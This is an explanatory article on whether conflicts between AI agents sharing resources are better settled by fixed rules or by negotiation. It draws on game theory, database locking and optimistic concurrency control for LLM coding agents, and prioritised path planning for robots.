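# Fixed arbitration rules versus negotiation for resolving conflicts between AI agents

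## What a conflict between agents is, and the two ways to settle it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions on its own, such as editing files, running commands or placing orders. When several agents work in the same place, they interfere with each other, and there has to be a way to decide which goes first.

Suppose two coding agents share one test machine, with agent A repairing a payment form and agent B speeding up a search page. Neither can hand in its work until its tests pass, and the machine can run only one set of tests at a time. If both start, they spoil each other's runs, and if both wait, the machine sits idle. *SCARCE* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, uses nearly the same set-up. Each agent has its own task and hard deadline, and all of them must take turns compiling and testing on a single machine.

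Agents are in conflict when their intended actions cannot all go ahead, or would interfere with one another. They need not be hostile. Two agents working for the same principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) can still conflict because neither had any sign that the other was about to start.

A fixed rule is a procedure, chosen before the conflict arises, that determines who goes first or who gives way. Examples are "first come, first served", "A before B", and a lock, which is a mark on the machine that makes everyone else wait until the lock's holder releases it. Negotiation is an exchange of proposals or messages in which the agents themselves settle the conflict after it has arisen. B might write that its run takes two minutes while A's takes an hour, and A might let B go first or refuse. The default outcome is what happens if negotiation ends without agreement.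 For example, nobody may get the machine, or A may get it anyway. In bargaining theory, the default affects the deal because a party that does well without agreement can hold out for more.

Whichever method produces the decision, something has to put it into effect. This is usually the runtime, the software that carries out agents' actions and can block, delay or undo them. In *SCARCE*, an agent cannot run any command outside its own time window and can only request one.

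Agents can get stuck under either method. Suppose the tests also need a shared database. A holds the machine and waits for the database, while B holds the database and waits for the machine, so neither can proceed. Engineers call this deadlock, and *DPBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that compete for shared resources, describes it as a circular wait that does not resolve. In livelock, the agents keep acting or talking in response to one another but make no progress. For example, A and B start together, detect the clash, back off for a minute, and start together again. Starvation is harder to spot because the system as a whole looks healthy. Under "A before B", if A always has another run ready, the machine stays busy but B never gets to use it.

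### Who decides, and when

Arbitration and mediation are related to negotiation, but both bring in a third party. According to *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems* (Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues, 2014), agents must accept the third party's decision in arbitration but can reject its proposal in mediation.

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, built both negotiation and rule-based procedures for a simulated power grid. One language-model agent represented an application that minimises the cost of electricity, the other an application that keeps reserves for emergencies, and they disagreed over how to use the same diesel generators and batteries. In the first mode, the agents exchanged offers directly. In the second, a mediator agent collected their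 proposals and returned compromises. The third replaced the mediator with a deterministic program. Each round, the program averaged the two proposals, giving an agent more weight the closer it had moved to the previous average. If the agents reached no consensus in ten rounds, the final average became the default outcome. In the trial that the paper describes step by step, direct negotiation reached agreement in five rounds and mediation in nine. The deterministic procedure reached the ten-round limit without consensus because the reserve agent would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them.

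Over 20 trials, direct talk came closest to outcomes that nobody could improve for one agent without hurting the other, but its results varied a good deal. More structure made the results less efficient but more consistent, and split the sacrifice more evenly between the agents. All the trials cover one hour of one simulated day, so they are only weak evidence of this trade-off.

An arbitrator can decide with or without a fixed rule. A program that looks up "A before B" and blocks B applies a fixed rule, while a language model that judges each conflict case by case does not. Fixed rules and negotiation differ in who decides and when. The designer chooses a fixed rule in advance, without knowing the particular case, whereas negotiating agents decide when the conflict arises. In mixed forms, agents can agree in advance on a rule for later conflicts, or a human operator can step in after a conflict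 occurs.

A fixed rule can also take agents' reports as input. In an auction, the auctioneer may set the whole procedure beforehand, but the winner still depends on the bids. *SCARCE* is close to the border between fixed rules and negotiation. Its agents receive credits at the start of the run and bid for time slots during a negotiation of up to four phases. Each then casts a ballot that ranks the order of turns and states the time for each agent and the price it will pay. Stated bids are public, while remaining credits and deadlines are private. A scheduler then allots the machine. The agents negotiate at length, but the designer set the rule that converts their bids and ballots into machine time. In pure negotiation, machine time could be allotted only by the agents' agreement.

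### The test-machine game

A small game shows why agents need either a rule or negotiation. Two agents, A and B, each choose to go or wait without knowing the other's choice. If only one goes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, because the other's turn comes later. If both go or both wait, each gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
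| **A waits** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable: A goes and B waits, or the reverse. In each, neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, which is what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium. But there are two of them, and nothing in the game points identical agents to one over the other. If the agents really are interchangeable, the best they can do is randomise in the same way. Say B goes with probability *q*. Going then pays A 4(1 − *q*) on average, and waiting pays *q*. A has reason to randomise only if the two are equal:

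4(1 − *q*) = *q*, so *q* = 0.8.

The same holds for B, so both go at once with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wait with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore fail 68% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 0.8. Either agent would do better under a rule that always made it wait while the other went, because it would then get 1 every time.

Suppose both agents see the same coin toss, and A goes on heads while B goes on tails. They never clash, and each agent's expected payoff is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, about three times what it was without the coin.

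No one has to enforce the coin's result. If it shows heads, B expects A to go, and would get 0 instead of 1 by going too. A expects B to wait, and would give up 4 by waiting too. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the general definition. A random draw picks a combination of actions, and each player receives its own part as a suggestion. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. Private randomising is the special case in which each player uses a separate coin.

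For the test machine the definition comes down to two conditions on A, with mirror images for B. Write P for the probability that the signal gives to each outcome:

- A does best to obey "go" if 4 × P(A goes, B waits) ≥ P(both go).
- A does best to obey "wait" if P(A waits, B goes) ≥ 4 × P(both wait).

The fair coin meets the conditions, as do a loaded coin and one that always lands heads, which is the same as the rule "A before B". A priority order is therefore self-enforcing in this game, however unfair it is to B. Because all the conditions are linear, a coordinator can also compute which self-enforcing signal is best for the whole system. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) does this with a linear program. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) applies the same idea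 to airlines, which get private recommendations that they are free to ignore but have no incentive to ignore.

The signal works only if no agent gains by ignoring it. Aumann shows this limit with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both cooperate, each gets 2. A coin that picked one player to exploit the other would give each an average of 3, but the player due to receive 0 could get 1 by defecting. The test machine would have the same problem if an agent could jump the queue and still get clean results. A runtime would then have to enforce the signal.

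People do not always follow such signals even when the incentives are right. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had subjects play Chicken, a game in which two players each prefer to hold firm but lose most if both do. Each player could expect 5.4 from randomising privately and 6 from following a fair coin. Subjects typically followed recommendations only if obeying was an equilibrium and also paid more than the ordinary Nash equilibria. They were less likely to follow a set of recommendations that was also an equilibrium but paid 4.8. Fairness seems to matter as well. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports a different coordination game in which the experimenters publicly suggested an outcome. Players coordinated 98% of the time when the suggestion was fair and efficient, 40% when there was no suggestion, and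 16% when the suggestion was unfair.

### What free talk can do

A message can coordinate the agents as the coin does. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) ask when a listener should believe messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Suppose A writes "I am starting my tests now." If B acts on this and waits, A does best by starting, so the message is self-committing. It is also self-signaling, because A benefits from B believing it only if it is true. If A planned to wait and B believed the message, the machine would sit idle. B therefore has good reason to wait, which resolves the conflict.

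Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play a game of this type once per pairing and found that one-way messages worked best. According to Crawford, players coordinated 95% of the time when only one could speak, 55% when both announced their plans at the same moment, and 41% when neither could speak. If both players announce "I'm going", the messages don't help them coordinate. Three rounds of two-way messages raised the 55% to 63%.

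*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models this. Both players announce a plan at the same time. If the plans are compatible, the players carry them out. Otherwise they announce again, and if the rounds run out, each randomises privately. Talk achieves some coordination, but never complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly. With the payoffs of the test-machine game, the gain is very small. An agent that gives in gets only 1, so in a single round of talk each insists on going about 94% of the time. That round raises the expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.99 and cuts the failure rate from 68% to about 60%. Further rounds raise the payoff towards 1, but the failure rate never drops below 60%.

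That result depends on the agents being interchangeable and simply stating what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin note that players could instead use talk to simulate a coin toss. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and one goes first if the words match, the other if they differ. The two economists doubt that people would settle on this, and expect each side to argue for its favourite outcome. They conclude that a rigid convention may work better than talk when it is unclear who leads the conversation. They favour talk when interests coincide, because conventions rarely fit the situation at hand. Messages can also convey information that a coin toss can't, such as which agent's run is urgent.

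Agents can sometimes resolve a conflict without a rule or a message, by each guessing what the other will do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play one-shot games without communicating. Two hosted frontier models beat the equilibrium benchmark almost everywhere. But when the two copies had to act differently, several smaller open-weight models got close to the worst possible result, probably because identical reasoning from the same information leads to the same move. These models lacked symmetry breaking, which is any device (an index, a coin toss, a message) that makes identical agents act differently.

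The question agents have to answer affects how easily they agree. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated robots that wanted the same destination. Each robot's copy of the model saw everyone's distances and had to name the robot that should get it. The copies only had to give the same answer, which identical copies are good at. Five of seven models agreed on the first try in more than 90% of conflicts, and with every model the team finished sooner on average than under the rule that the lowest-numbered robot wins. The other two models agreed only 71% and 61% of the time. When copies disagreed, a fixed rule gave them one more try and then settled the conflict by a random draw.

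### An older version of the same choice

Programmers of agents faced this choice well before language models. *Autonomous Agents Coordination*, a 2011 paper by Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli, describes a system that offers both methods. At each time step, every agent sends its next action to a central process, the supervisor, which checks whether the actions' effects are compatible. Two actions conflict if they would give the same property of the world different values. The supervisor first blocks the actions of low-priority agents. If a conflict remains, the supervisor can settle it by picking one action at random or by computing a maximal set of compatible actions. Or it can report the conflict to the agents and wait while they resolve it, using instructions that the programmer attached to each action, such as "give up" or "try again after two steps".

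In their worked example, three agents try to set one variable to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The third has lower priority and drops out. A referee might then choose the first agent by alphabetical order, which sets the variable to 1. If the remaining two follow their own instructions instead, one postpones its action, the other abandons its own, and nothing happens in that step, as in the "both wait" cell of the test-machine game. The negotiation in the prototype avoids this waste. It still follows a fixed rule, under which agents take turns in a set order and stop as soon as the remaining actions are compatible. It always ends, because every action has a finite list of instructions. Dovier and colleagues call the procedure relatively rigid, though they also warn that a supervisor who decides everything may become a bottleneck.

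There are three positions on this choice. Some people favor fixed rules, where designers settle conflicts in advance, because agents can then act immediately and everyone can predict the result. Others favor negotiation between the agents, because the relevant facts often become known only when a conflict arises. A third group combines the two, letting agents negotiate under a fixed rule that limits what they can agree to and determines what happens if they don't agree.

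## The case for fixed rules in shared files and databases

Two agents that need the same test machine conflict as soon as both start, but conflicts between agents editing the same code take longer to develop. Each agent reads some files, reasons for several minutes and then writes, which causes damage if the other agent has changed the code in the meantime. Database engineers dealt with this problem in the 1970s using fixed rules that the system enforces. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers of multi-agent systems should do the same, because badly timed reads and writes cause many failures that look like poor communication.

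### Stale reads and lost updates

The main example in *Position* has two coding agents and two files. Agent A reads `utils.py`, a file of helper functions, and starts writing `main.py`, which calls a helper named `f_A`. Meanwhile, agent B tidies up `utils.py` and renames the helper `func_A`. Each agent does its task correctly, but `main.py` calls a function that no longer exists. The slides for *Position* show the program stopping with an import error. A's mistake was a stale read, meaning that it relied on data that had changed since it looked.

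A lost update can happen when agent A speeds up one function in `utils.py` while agent B fixes a bug in another. Both start from the same version and save the whole file, so whichever agent saves last erases the other's work. No error appears, and neither agent knows that anything is missing.

Databases have the same hazards, but language models make them much more likely. A simple tool call takes milliseconds, while the reasoning before it takes seconds or minutes. Suppose other agents change a file once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance of a change is less than 1 in 100,000 during a five-millisecond operation, but 39% during five minutes of reasoning.

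Agents can only negotiate over a conflict they have noticed. In the `utils.py` example, neither A nor B has a reason to message the other, but a runtime that carries out both agents' reads and writes can detect the overlap. Agents can also act on outdated messages. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which A broadcasts a plan, B sends a correction, and C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.

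They also object to leaving conflicts to capable models because conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. If each pair of agents has an independent 5% chance of a clash, five agents have a 40% chance of at least one and ten agents have a 90% chance. This shows that large teams need some way to resolve conflicts, but not that it must be a fixed rule. Their other objections are more specific to negotiation. Negotiating in natural language uses inference that could have gone into the task, and nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. A transcript records what the agents said, but it gives an engineer little basis for predicting what they will do next time, whereas a lock or a version check works the same way every time.

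It is less certain how many failures these hazards explain. Yang and colleagues cite Silo-Bench, a benchmark for teams of agents, in which premature submission accounts for 37.2% of failures and lack of consensus for 29.9%. They attribute both to missing concurrency control, but an agent that submits too early may simply have misjudged its task. Their evidence from CAID, a system for coding agents, is more direct. Agents that shared one workspace succeeded 55.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (57.2%). When each agent had its own copy of the files and the system checked changes before merging them, success rose to 63.3%.

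### Why dividing up the files is not enough

The simplest fixed rule gives each agent its own files to write. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's agent teams use a version of this rule, in which the agents' prompts include an instruction to work on separate sets of files. The rule prevents lost updates but not stale reads.

Lyu and colleagues observed such a failure on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A faulty update had left several services on a bad software version. Agent A had to find and repair them, while agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them, running the same version as the original. A listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and B read the original's version number before A repaired it. The agents never wrote to the same object and both reported success, but the copy was still on the bad version.

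If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found the copy among the faulty services and repaired it too. The actual result matches neither order. In database theory, a transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as everything an agent does to rename a function. Results like this one are ruled out by requiring runs to be serializable, which means that running transactions concurrently must have the same effect as running them one after another in some order.

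Serializability assumes that each transaction would do the right thing if it ran alone, so it does not correct the errors of an agent that writes bad code. It also does not determine which transaction goes first. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) give the example of airline bookings in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*. No acceptable run sells a seat twice, but which passenger gets which seat can vary between runs. Someone who cares which agent goes first needs a further rule or a negotiation.

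### Two-phase locking

Locks are the usual way to make runs serializable. Bernstein and Newcomer (2001), in *Locking*, distinguish read locks, which several transactions can hold on the same data at once, from write locks, which exclude everyone else. But locking each item before using it is not enough. Eswaran and colleagues show this with two values, here called *x* and *y*, that must always be equal. One transaction adds 100 to each value and the other doubles each value. If both values start at 100, they end at 400 or at 300, depending on which transaction runs first, but they remain equal. Now suppose that the adding transaction releases its lock on *x* before it locks *y*:

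1. The first transaction locks *x*, raises it to 200 and releases it.
2. The second locks both values, doubles *x* to 400 and *y* to 200, and releases them.
3. The first locks *y* and raises it to 300.

Every change took place under a lock, yet *x* is 400 and *y* is 300. Two-phase locking prevents this by forbidding a transaction to take any new lock once it has released one. Each transaction therefore collects locks in one phase and releases them in the next. The adding transaction would have to keep its lock on *x* until it had locked *y*, so the doubling transaction could not run between the two additions.

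The proof that this always works compares when each transaction releases its first lock. Suppose transaction S uses an item that transaction T has changed. T must have released its lock on that item before S could lock it. S was still acquiring locks then, so it had not yet released any. T's first release therefore came before S's. The same holds for every such pair, so the transactions cannot depend on one another in a circle, and running them one at a time in the order of their first releases would give the same result.

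In the `utils.py` case, A would keep its read lock on the file until it had finished `main.py`. B would wait until then to start renaming, so it would find A's new call and could update it.

This guarantee holds only if every transaction obeys the rule. Eswaran and colleagues prove that any transaction that breaks it can produce a wrong result when combined with some transaction that follows it. A runtime can enforce the rule without the agents' help. Bernstein and Newcomer describe how a database sets the locks itself whenever a program reads or writes, and holds them until the program commits (declares its transaction finished and its changes final) or aborts (gives up, so that the database undoes the changes). The programmer only marks where the transaction begins and ends. This is an advantage with language models, which may handle locks badly if they have to manage them through prompts.

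The theorem also assumes that transactions affect each other only through data that the locks cover. Bernstein and Newcomer show how a message can violate this assumption. Transaction T sends transaction S a message, S uses it and changes a file, and T then reads the changed file. S must come after T because S used T's message, but also before T because T read S's change. No serial order meets both conditions, even though both transactions followed the locking rule. Agents that message each other freely during a transaction can therefore lose the protection of their locks. Agents can prevent this by sending the messages through shared data that the locks cover, or by waiting until one transaction has committed before using its output in another.

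### Preventing deadlock

Two-phase locking makes agents hold some resources while they wait for others, so it can lead to deadlock, as when A held the test machine, B held the database and each waited for the other. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, identify four conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use the resource at a time.
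- Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from an agent before it has finished.
- Circular wait: each agent in a circle holds something that the next one wants.

A rule that removes any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, since two agents cannot safely rewrite the same file at once. Coffman and colleagues credit the other three remedies to the engineer J. W. Havender. Agents can request everything they need at the start, which removes the hold-and-wait condition but leaves resources idle for long periods. If the system refuses an agent's request, the agent can release what it holds and ask again, which works well only if the system can save and restore the agent's progress with little overhead. The designer can also number all the resources and let agents request them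 only in increasing order.

Numbering the resources prevents circular waits. Suppose the test machine is 1 and the database is 2. An agent that holds the database may not ask for the machine, so B would have had to take the machine first, and the deadlock could not have occurred. The argument extends to any number of agents. Each one waits for a resource with a higher number than anything it holds, so the numbers rise along any chain of waiting agents, and the chain can never lead back to its start.

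A fixed request order depends on agents knowing what they will need early enough to ask in that order, and on every request following it. IBM's OS/360 operating system acquired storage, devices and data in a fixed order when it started jobs. Coffman and colleagues note that this prevented some deadlocks, but that programs could still create a circular wait through separate locking commands that the order did not cover.

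A system can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. It tracks which agents are waiting for which, looks for cycles, and aborts one of the agents in each cycle. Coffman and colleagues describe methods for choosing the agent whose abort is least disruptive.

### Wait-die and wound-wait

Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1978), in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems*, published two rules that prevent deadlock without a map or a numbering of resources. Each transaction gets a timestamp when it first starts, and the rules compare the stamps whenever two transactions want the same lock. Take an older transaction stamped 10 and a younger one stamped 20. The University of Washington's *Two TS Schemes* sets out what happens in each case:

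| Rule | 10 wants a lock that 20 holds | 20 wants a lock that 10 holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait-die** | 10 waits | 20 aborts and restarts, still stamped 20 |
| **Wound-wait** | 20 aborts and restarts, still stamped 20; 10 gets the lock | 20 waits |

Suppose transaction 10 holds the test machine, transaction 20 holds the database, and each wants the other's resource. Wait-die and wound-wait both let 10, the older transaction, go ahead. Under wait-die, 10 waits for the database. When 20 asks for the machine, the runtime aborts 20, which frees the database for 10. Under wound-wait, 20 may wait for the machine, but the runtime takes the database from 20 as soon as 10 asks for it.

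Wait-die prevents cycles of waiting transactions because each transaction waits only for younger ones. Timestamps therefore increase along any chain of waiting transactions, so the chain cannot return to its start. Wound-wait also prevents cycles, since each transaction waits only for older ones and the timestamps always decrease.

Letting a restarted transaction keep its original timestamp prevents starvation. If its timestamp is 20, only transactions with lower timestamps can cause it to abort, and no new ones can appear because later arrivals get higher timestamps. Emory University's course notes explain that once the older transactions have finished, it is the oldest in the system and nothing can abort it. If it got a new timestamp at each restart, it might always be younger than some competitor.

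This depends on every older transaction finishing eventually. If the agent stamped 10 never stops, the agent stamped 20 may never get its turn. The runtime also has to issue the stamps, since an agent that could choose its own would choose a low one. Both rules assume that aborting a transaction wastes little work. Under wait-die, agent 20 might restart, request the same lock and abort again many times while agent 10 is still reasoning. Under wound-wait, agent 20 might lose an hour's work a minute before finishing.

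### Working without locks

Locks make agents wait even when no conflict would have occurred. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) proposed letting transactions run freely and checking for conflicts at the end. Gribble and Fox's summary of the paper lists its objections to locking: even read-only transactions have to take locks, no general locking method avoids deadlock, and locking may be necessary only in the worst case.

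Under optimistic concurrency control, the system records the version of each item a transaction reads, and the transaction writes only to a private copy. Before the transaction commits, the system checks whether another transaction has changed any of the items it read. If none has changed, the system installs all the writes at once. Otherwise, it discards them and the transaction starts again. A would read version 7 of `utils.py` and write a private version of `main.py`. If B had meanwhile committed version 8 of `utils.py`, A's commit would fail, and A would see the new name on its second attempt.

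The result is serializable in the order of the commits. Transactions cannot deadlock because none holds a lock while it works. The system as a whole makes progress, since one transaction fails only because another has succeeded. But a long transaction can starve if shorter ones keep changing what it has read. Optimistic methods work best when conflicts are rare, according to University of Washington (2020) course slides.

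*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. S-Bus sits between the agents and their shared documents and records which version of each document it sends to each agent, so the agents do not have to declare what they have read. In Khan's example, several agents work on a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read a description of the database and start writing a migration script and some tests. Another agent then changes the description to a different kind of database. When the first two try to commit, S-Bus rejects their work because the description has changed since they read it. They read the new description and redo the work.

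In Khan's test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 commits were based on inconsistent views of the documents with the check off, compared with none of 638 with it on. But the check compares version numbers, not meanings. When several agents wrote to the same document, the final text contained contradictions in 85.6% of runs without the check and in every run with it. This happened because S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, including incompatible ones. Khan therefore recommends it only where each agent writes to its own document.

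### Orders fixed before execution, and leases

Under optimistic control, the serial order is set as transactions commit. A system can instead fix the order in advance by numbering the transactions and ensuring that the result is the same as if they had run one at a time in that order. In basic timestamp ordering, the system rejects any operation that arrives after a conflicting operation from a higher-numbered transaction. If transaction 20 has already read `utils.py`, transaction 10 may no longer change it, because 20 should have seen that change. The system aborts 10 and restarts it with a later number. Georgia Tech's *Timestamp Ordering* notes that deadlock cannot occur because no transaction ever waits, but that a long transaction may starve if short ones keep conflicting with it. Wait-die protects a restarted transaction by letting it keep its old number, but that wouldn't work here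 because the same operation would be rejected again.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that lets agents call tools as they go but delays making the effects final. Each transaction gets a number, called an epoch, and the runtime records everything the transaction reads or may change. When the agent has finished the transaction, the runtime closes this list. A transaction numbered 20 that has used `utils.py` and `main.py` can then commit once all lower-numbered work on those two files has finished, without waiting for work on other files. If an earlier transaction has changed something that transaction 20 read, the runtime aborts transaction 20 and runs it again.

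This gives each resource a definite order of commits. It assumes that every tool call passes through the runtime, that the runtime can identify which resources each call touches, and that the program managing the agents can detect when no earlier work is still to come. A hung agent can therefore delay every agent behind it on the same resource until a time limit expires.

In any scheme where agents wait for locks, an agent that crashes while holding one could block the others forever. A lease is a lock with an expiry time, which the holder must renew if it needs longer. A dead agent therefore blocks the others only until its lease runs out. This is safe only if a holder that fails to renew has stopped. If agent A reasons for six minutes under a five-minute lease without renewing it, the runtime treats it as crashed and gives the file to agent B. A then finishes and overwrites B's work. Numbering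 the leases in order prevents this, because the runtime refuses any write made under a lease older than the current one, and A has to start again. Khan's system also limits the length of each agent's session, and its safety guarantee depends on that limit being longer than the longest task.

### Which assumptions agents strain

Yang and colleagues don't think developers can apply these methods unchanged to language-model agents. Engineers designed the methods for transactions that are short, have known reads, are easy to repeat and can be undone. The work of language-model agents fits all four assumptions poorly.

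When transactions are long, releasing locks early allows conflicts, while holding them throughout can make agents wait a long time. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with agents that handled a retailer's orders. Some agents tried to cancel an order while others changed its delivery address, and each called a language model between reading the order and writing to it. When agents locked the order separately for each call, four agents produced 3 conflicting results per run and eight produced 7, as many as with no locks, because the order was unlocked while the agents planned. A single lock that an agent held from start to finish eliminated the errors, but it also made agents wait when they were working on different orders. Two-phase locking with one lock per order would avoid that delay, but agents sharing an order would still have to wait while another agent reasoned, which can take minutes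 in real tasks.

As for known reads, Eswaran and colleagues observed in 1976 that one usually cannot tell in advance which data a transaction will use. Agents make this worse. They read far more than they need, searching whole repositories and listing whole directories, so a strict rule makes them wait or start again over changes unrelated to their plans. They also rely on documents without a new read for the runtime to record, because a document from an earlier step stays in the model's context. In one of Khan's experiments, only 26.1% of the references that agents made in a single step matched a read that the server had logged in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised the figure to 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. But agents often reported documents they had not used, and Khan estimates the true coverage at below 70%. The check would miss a conflict over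 an unlogged read.

Declaring each tool's resources by hand introduces errors. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately declared too few resources, their runtime let through 66 conflicting results in 200 trials. Declaring too many is safer but makes unrelated work wait.

The number of retries grows very quickly as tasks get longer. If others change a file once every ten minutes on average, a five-minute task that must start over after any change needs 1.6 attempts on average, while a thirty-minute task needs about 20, or up to ten hours of inference. Splitting the task into smaller transactions helps, and so does faster inference, which Yang and colleagues treat as equivalent to shorter transactions. They conclude that neither locks nor optimistic control is better in general, since locks make agents wait and optimistic control makes them repeat work. In tests by Lyu and colleagues on heavily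 contended tasks, both methods lost nearly all the benefit of running agents in parallel, with 0.81 deadlocks per trial under two-phase locking and 0.95 aborts per trial under optimistic control.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the system can undo a write. Wound-wait, deadlock recovery and optimistic concurrency control all depend on abandoning a transaction without leaving traces. An agent that repairs a live cluster has to apply each change and watch what happens. Lyu and colleagues point out that it can't work on a private copy, because nobody can copy a running cluster and merge it back later. Agents can reverse some changes, for example by cancelling a hotel reservation, but they can't take back an email.

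Mohammadi and colleagues built a runtime that delays actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through at once, each with a cancellation prepared, but the runtime sends the email only after the whole transaction commits. They ran 500 trials in which the transaction failed and the email should not have gone out. A system that reversed actions afterwards sent it in 400 of them, and one that restored an earlier saved state and retried sent it in 200. Their runtime sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where the transaction succeeded. When they wrongly labelled the email as reversible, the runtime sent 300 of 500 emails.

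Holding actions back can still fail when a transaction contains two irreversible actions. The runtime has to release one first, and it cannot recall that action if the other then fails permanently. *Atomix* stops at that point and records what it has already released. Avoiding the problem would require the mail server or payment service to support a joint commit, but ordinary web services and mail servers do not.

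## The case for fixed rules among robots and vehicles

A robot or car has to settle a conflict before it moves, because it can't undo a collision, or most of its other actions, the way a database can abort a transaction and run it again. Some remedies for deadlock don't carry over from databases either. A stuck transaction can release all its locks and start again, but a robot always occupies some floor space and can give it up only by moving to another space.

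Vehicles may also have too little time to negotiate. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) simulates a crossroads that cars approach from about 125 metres away at up to 25 metres per second. At top speed, a car covers that distance in five seconds, and a language model could easily take that long to produce a single message. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners rely on fixed rules for similar reasons.

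When two identical robots reach a narrow doorway together, stopping to let the other go first doesn't always help. They are in the same position as the agents in the test-machine game, and may block each other or move back and forth in step unless something breaks the symmetry, as Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*. One of the simplest ways to break it is a right-hand rule, in which the robot on the right goes first or stalled robots all circle clockwise around one another. The rule requires no messages, but it gives no preference to a robot with an urgent load.

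### Planning one robot at a time

A warehouse may have hundreds of robots, and a doorway rule does not tell them which routes to take. Researchers call the problem of planning routes that avoid collisions multi-agent path finding. In the standard version, the floor is divided into cells, and at each time step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell, and they may not swap cells in one step, because they would meet halfway. The number of possible joint plans grows exponentially with the number of robots, so searching for the best plan soon becomes slow as robots are added.

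In 1987, Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez published a shortcut that researchers call prioritised planning. The designer ranks the robots, and the planner gives the top robot the shortest path to its target, ignoring the others. The planner then finds a path for the second robot, treating the first as a moving obstacle whose position at every step is known. The third robot has to avoid the first two, and so on. A robot that has reached its target stays there and remains an obstacle. The planner handles each robot only once, because no robot changes its path for a lower-ranked one.

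The ranking can decide whether this works at all, as Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) show in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*. In one of their examples, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a bay beside cell 3 that holds one robot. Robot A is in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Robot B is in cell 3 and has to reach cell 2. If A plans first, it drives straight through, and B can use the bay to avoid it:

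| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 1 | cell 2 | bay |
| 2 | cell 3 | bay |
| 3 | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 4 | cell 5 | cell 2 |

If B plans first, it moves to cell 2 and stays there. A can never get past, so the planner fails although a solution exists.

Trying both orders would solve this case, but Ma and colleagues prove that some solvable problems cannot be solved with any fixed order. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) describes one in which two neighbouring robots have to change places and the only room to pass is off to one side. Suppose A is in cell 1 of the same corridor, B is in cell 2, and they must swap. If A plans first, it takes cell 2 and stays there, which blocks B from reaching cell 1. If B plans first, it moves into cell 1 at once, and A has no way out.

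They can swap if B goes into the bay, A drives past it to cell 4, B comes out and drives to cell 1, and A returns to cell 2. A has to overshoot its target to make room for B. A robot at the top of a fixed ranking never does that, because it plans its route without considering the others.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the building's layout. Ma and colleagues call a problem well-formed if every robot can stand at its start or its target forever without blocking the others. Any ranking then works, because in the worst case each robot can wait at its start until every higher-ranked robot has arrived.

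A planner can also search for a good ranking. In Priority-Based Search, an algorithm by Ma and colleagues, every robot first plans as if it were alone. When two paths collide, the algorithm ranks one robot above the other and replans the lower one's path. If this doesn't produce a solution, it goes back and tries the opposite ranking. In tests on 20-by-20 grids, the total travel time was never more than 4% above the optimum. Rankings fixed in advance gave times more than 5% above it, and often much worse. Fixed rankings also failed more often, especially when robots with short journeys came first, because those robots arrived early and then blocked the others.

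Even this search cannot solve the swap in the corridor. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) attributes such failures to how long a priority lasts. Once A ranks above B, B must keep out of A's way for the whole journey, not just where their paths first collided.

### Lending priority to the robot in the way

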